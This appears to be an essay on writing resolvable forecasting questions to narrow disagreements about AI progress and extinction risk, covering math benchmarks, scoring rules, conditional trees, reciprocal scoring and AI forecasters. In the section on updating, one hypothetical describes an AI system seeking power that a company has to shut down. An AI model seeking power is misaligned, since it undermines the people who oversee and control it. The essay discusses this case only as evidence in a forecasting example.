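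Results differ even within mathematics. First Proof (2026) tested AI on ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had written in 12 pages or less but not published. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36, and a system that combined it with other models answered nine. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave GPT-6 Astra and four other models 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the others solved none.

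If the sceptic says that real research means answering questions nobody has answered, and the concerned person accepts this, the Erdős test suits them both. It is also better evidence than a company's announcements. The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that AI developers announce successes and not failures, often don't disclose costs, and leave it unclear how much people helped. OpenAI's 372 problems, for instance, came from about 4,000 that it gave its model. The Erdős test has a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget, and nobody helps the models.

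A forecast's date should leave the outcome uncertain. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got six or seven of First Proof's problems right in June 2026. "Nine out of ten by the end of 2027" would have been a reasonable forecast then, but a system got nine out of ten on a new set of problems four months later. AI has barely started on the Erdős problems, so the end of 2027 is still a reasonable date for a forecast about them.

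A forecast also needs a source and rules for deciding the answer. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) is a good example. The organisers named the five systems and the dates in advance and gave each system one attempt at each problem. About 30 referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the organisers published everything, including the referees' reports. The referees scored correctness, writing and credit to earlier work separately. The best system got nine answers right, but a third of its answers received negative scores for writing, so a forecast has to specify which score counts. The same problem arises with OpenAI's release, where 63% of the problems had full solutions but only 42% had a complete computer-checked proof.

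A computer checks every proof in the Erdős test, which leaves little to argue about. The main difficulty is that somebody may publish a solution before the test, and a later model may have learned it. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their design doesn't solve this. The two people could agree to count only problems that are still open on the day. They should also imagine awkward results, such as a system that solves half the problems at $400 each. If that would start an argument, they should change the rules now. They might end up with this:

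> By 31 December 2027, will Epoch AI report that one AI system has proved or disproved at least a quarter of the FrontierMath Erdős problems still open on the day of the test, without human help and for at most $300 a problem? The question is void if Epoch has stopped running the test or if fewer than 40 problems are still open.

Finally, they write down their probabilities and what each of them will conclude from a yes and from a no. Suppose the larger question they care about is whether strong AGI will exist by 2040. The numbers here are invented:

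| | Sceptic | Concerned person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 5% | 60% |
| Strong AGI by 2040: forecast now | 10% | 50% |
| Forecast after a yes | 30% | 60% |
| Forecast after a no | 9% | 35% |

They can't fill in the last row freely. If the sceptic planned to say 30% after a yes and 10% after a no, the forecast now should be 11%, the average of the two weighted by how likely the sceptic thinks each answer is. In this example, either answer would narrow the gap between them, from 40 percentage points now to 30 after a yes or 26 after a no.

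### How well a question separates two people

Brier scores (squared errors, with low scores best) show how much each person stands to lose.

| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| Concerned person, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Anyone who says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If both people say 50%, they get the same score whatever happens, and the result favours neither of them, however important the subject is.

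The sceptic, who thinks a yes has a 5% chance, expects to score about 0.05 on average and expects the concerned person to score 0.35. The concerned person expects to score 0.24 and expects the sceptic to score 0.54. Each expects to win by about 0.30, which is the square of the gap between their forecasts (0.55 × 0.55). This rule works for any two forecasts, so it is a quick way to compare possible questions. With forecasts of 45% and 55%, the expected margin would be only 0.01.

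Even a good question rarely settles who has the better view. A yes would be strong evidence for the concerned person's view, because it is 12 times as likely on their forecast as on the sceptic's. A no is only about 2.4 times as likely on the sceptic's forecast, so someone who had trusted the two equally would still give the concerned person's view a 30% chance of being the better one. After three noes to independent questions with the same forecasts, that chance would fall to about 7%. Writing several questions is therefore better, though the rival authors' workshop in 2025 showed how hard it can be to find even one on which the forecasts differ widely.

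### Why the risk dispute can survive a good question

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median forecast for existential catastrophe was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Suppose researchers find something that both sides think is ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. To update correctly, each side converts its probability into odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't) and multiplies by ten. The concerned group's odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of 71%. The sceptics' odds rise from about 0.0012 to 0.012, which is a probability of 1.2%.

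The concerned side's odds are still about 208 times the sceptics', as they were before the discovery, but the gap in percentage points is now much wider. The table shows the effect of more independent evidence of the same strength.

| Pieces of evidence | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 2 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 3 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
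| 4 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

In the second and third rows, both sides have fully understood the evidence and reacted to it in the same way. To an outsider, though, these rows would look like growing polarisation, with at least one side ignoring the evidence. Four such discoveries would bring the two sides close to agreement, but the catastrophe may happen before all four are made.

The outsider can still learn something about whose starting estimate was better. Suppose the discovery had a 50% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. The concerned side should have given the discovery a 14% chance overall, and the sceptics about 5%. If it happens, someone who had trusted both sides equally should favour the concerned side's starting estimate by almost three to one.

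The two sides' estimates will move closer together if they expect different evidence. Suppose the sceptics' estimate is low mainly because they think AI will never seek power, and then a company has to shut down a system that does. The sceptics might consider this incident 100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The concerned side might consider it only twice as likely, because they expected such incidents even if AI turns out fine. The sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.12% to 11% and the concerned side's from 20% to 33%, so the ratio of their odds would fall from 208 to about four.

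The two sides can also make progress when they disagree about what the evidence means, as long as they can test that disagreement. If an AI system passes the Erdős threshold, the concerned person may take it as a sign that AI will soon do open-ended research, while the sceptic may reply that success is easier where a computer can check the answer. They could write a second question about whether the first system to pass will also, within a year, produce a paper that graders accept in a shadow evaluation. That would test the linking premise, which the first question does not test.

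### Conditional trees

It is hard to think of events that would change someone's mind about a catastrophe decades away. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for finding them. A conditional tree is a diagram of events, each labelled with how much it would raise or lower the chance of a final outcome. In the paper's illustration, learning that someone is vaccinated halves the chance that they have an infection, and then learning that they were exposed multiplies it by 3.5. A 10% chance would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

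Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named events, usually at three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot. They gave a new estimate for each event. The researchers offered $1,000 to people whose interviews produced the most valuable questions.

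Most of the interviewees' suggestions were too vague to check, such as "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (the study of how AI models work inside). A team of question writers drafted several versions of each suggestion, looked for cases where the rules would give a misleading yes or no, and changed thresholds that made the answer almost certain. They ended up with 75 questions. One is whether AI systems in any country will, by 2030, take away people's access to basic parts of life on a large scale. An asset freeze affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year would count, as would stopping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

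Eight superforecasters then made forecasts, including how each answer would change their estimate of extinction risk. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. They measured each question's value of information as a percentage of the maximum possible, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions.

| Question | Origin | Average value |
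|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response fails | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI takes away access to basic parts of life | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success of "superalignment" | Website | 0.28% |
| Human–machine intelligence parity | Website | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the method made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 40 attempts. But these figures come from eight people predicting their own reactions, sometimes after less than a minute's thought. Nobody will know until the questions start to resolve in 2030 whether the forecasters change their minds as they predicted. The method also took a lot of work, and it is designed to find questions that matter to one person, which won't necessarily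 bring two people's views closer.

Two people can still use trees to find where they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking someone else's tree and filling in your own probabilities. If a sceptic gets 0.1% from a concerned person's tree and the concerned person got 20%, they can compare their numbers branch by branch. Metaculus has put four of the most informative questions online, along with the question about extinction, for anyone to forecast.

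### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast can be right and still mislead people about policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

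For example, suppose a severe epidemic and a mild one are equally likely. Without a mask mandate, the severe one would kill 500,000 people and the mild one 100,000. A mandate would cut deaths by a fifth in either case. Governments have an 80% chance of ordering masks in the severe epidemic and a 20% chance in the mild one. The correct forecast is then 336,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 180,000 if there isn't. Anyone who read the difference as the effect of masks would wrongly conclude that masks cause 156,000 additional deaths.

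Forecasts about AI can mislead in the same way. Governments may be most likely to pass strict AI laws after a frightening accident, so a forecaster could correctly give catastrophe a higher chance if such laws pass than if they don't, even if the laws reduce the danger. A sceptic would be wrong to use those two numbers as an argument against regulation.

Ordinary conditional forecasts are still useful. People looking for warning signs need to know what they could infer from an event, whether or not it causes the outcome, and McCaslin and colleagues didn't require their trees to be causal. But a government choosing a policy needs a causal forecast. Karger and colleagues recommend asking people to imagine that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, and to compare the result with a forecast without the policy. Nobody can score this causal forecast against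 what happened, because only one of the two worlds can be observed.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which lets organisers reward forecasters without waiting until 2100 for the outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of the other team. If you expect the other team to work hard and be accurate, your best strategy is to do the same.

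This method can fail if forecasters all expect each other to answer zero, because zero then wins the prize. It therefore needs forecasters who expect each other to make a serious effort. Forecasters may also leave out something important because they think the other team won't know it. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure report, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%.

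In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. Everyone answered ten questions about things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of the month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for coming close to the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by luck. The table shows the median error, measured in standard deviations from the luck group's average, so lower numbers are better.

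| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Rewarded by luck | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters themselves | −0.87 |

The first two groups did equally well on this measure, though people rewarded for accuracy did slightly better on another measure that covered their whole range of estimates. Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters to estimate how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and the teams reached similar conclusions.

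Research helps with these subjects, since anyone can look up oil prices or past epidemics. It is much less clear that more effort brings people closer to the truth about extinction. Reciprocal scoring also rewards forecasters for a mistake they all share.

The method might be more useful for measuring misunderstanding. If a team of sceptics predicted the concerned team's median forecast on 30 questions, and the concerned team predicted the sceptics' median, their scores would show how well each side knew what the other expected. That would be a fairer test than asking each side whether it feels understood, although a sceptic could predict the concerned team's numbers perfectly and still not know the reasons for them.

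### Whether AI forecasters can help

AI systems can now make forecasts quickly and cheaply. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking one in July 2026 to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used smaller agents to do research and produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, for $8. A second system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%, depending on how one interpreted the question's ambiguous wording.

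By November, Alexander (2026) thought that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*). There is good evidence that they equalled them, but weaker evidence that they beat them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. However, the superforecasters had last forecast for it in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison with a "frozen human baseline". Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had clearly beaten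 that price, so a program that copied it would have done well.

Metaculus compares people and AI on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual AI.

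Ordinary questions are the easy part, though. Alexander lists three harder tasks, and arguments about AI risk involve all of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional was. Experts interviewed for an article about a year later expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters.

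An AI could in principle build a causal forecast from many conditional forecasts, by comparing worlds that are alike in every important way except the policy. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to work through but manageable for a machine. Researchers at the institute are testing this approach in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, so causal questions about the game have answers they can check. Success there wouldn't prove that AI can do the same for real governments.

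The third task is forecasting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. If AI forecasters underestimate AI progress as people do, asking them to judge an argument about AI's future won't help much.

People may also ignore them. Alexander asked two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting money and energy into such a treaty. He decided the question was probably too unusual for the systems to judge. He may well be right, but he admits that he rejected their forecasts the first time those forecasts really challenged his worldview.

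For now, AI forecasters are probably more useful for improving questions than for answering them. Two people could ask several systems to interpret a draft question, which would expose ambiguities like the one in the question about colds. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest using language models to reduce the work of building conditional trees.

AI forecasting is a good subject for a checkable forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, because they think most of the remaining error is chance. Alexander expects the answer to be clear by about mid-2028. If AI far surpasses the best human teams, he thinks people should expect it to do the same with other skills, and if it levels off, Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human limits gains support. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues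 that he trusts the trend too much. Both sides still need a rule for "meaningfully", such as a statistically significant win over the Metaculus professionals in three seasons out of four.

### Whether probabilities of extinction are any use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore numbers like 0.12% and 20%. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they think that nobody can justify these estimates and that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a number it can't explain.

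"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" considers three ways to justify a probability. An insurer uses records of similar drivers, but there are no records of anything similar to extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and data on small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI development. That leaves personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on a graph of the results.

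People often defend personal judgement by pointing to a forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. So a forecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk by a factor of thousands without anyone noticing.

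Track records can also favour people who underestimate rare disasters. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) imagines a world where a great catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. The catastrophe will take 50 years on average to arrive, and until it does, anyone who says 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. He adds that the choice of forecasters matters. His own forecasting group expected bigger changes from AI than the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did.

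The argument about rare events applies better to a dispute between 1% and one in a million than to one between 0.12% and 20%. If there were 20 independent dangers like AI and none led to disaster, that would be strong evidence against the 20% estimate, because under that estimate the chance of no disasters would be only about 1%. But there aren't 20 such dangers, and data on present systems can't substitute for them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that an estimate based on deaths AI has caused so far would probably be very low, but it would describe current technology, not the future technology people fear.

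Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of existential risk are unreliable, but they also conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, which is itself such a forecast. They recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay agreed, but made a good reply that under this uncertainty the risk could be high as well as low, and asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if it is high.

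Their best defence is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a government, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. Tegmark put the burden on the other side in the Munk Debate, and no forecast can settle who should bear it. A government that declines to act is also judging that the risk is low enough, whether or not it writes down a number.

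Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a median of 20% from 11 people shouldn't go straight into a cost-benefit calculation. It is also unclear what such numbers mean. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which astonished experts. But such numbers can help two people find out where they disagree, even if they are useless for cost-benefit calculations. The sceptic who says 0.12% and the concerned person who says 20% can't both be close to the truth, and their conditional forecasts show which events they should watch.

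Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects because forecasters can build a track record on them. But they warn that people often make a milestone easy to check by making it trivial. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but thought a yes would mean little for policy because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The Erdős question has some of the same weakness. A sceptic who would consider a yes unimportant should say so before the test, and both sides should then write a harder question.
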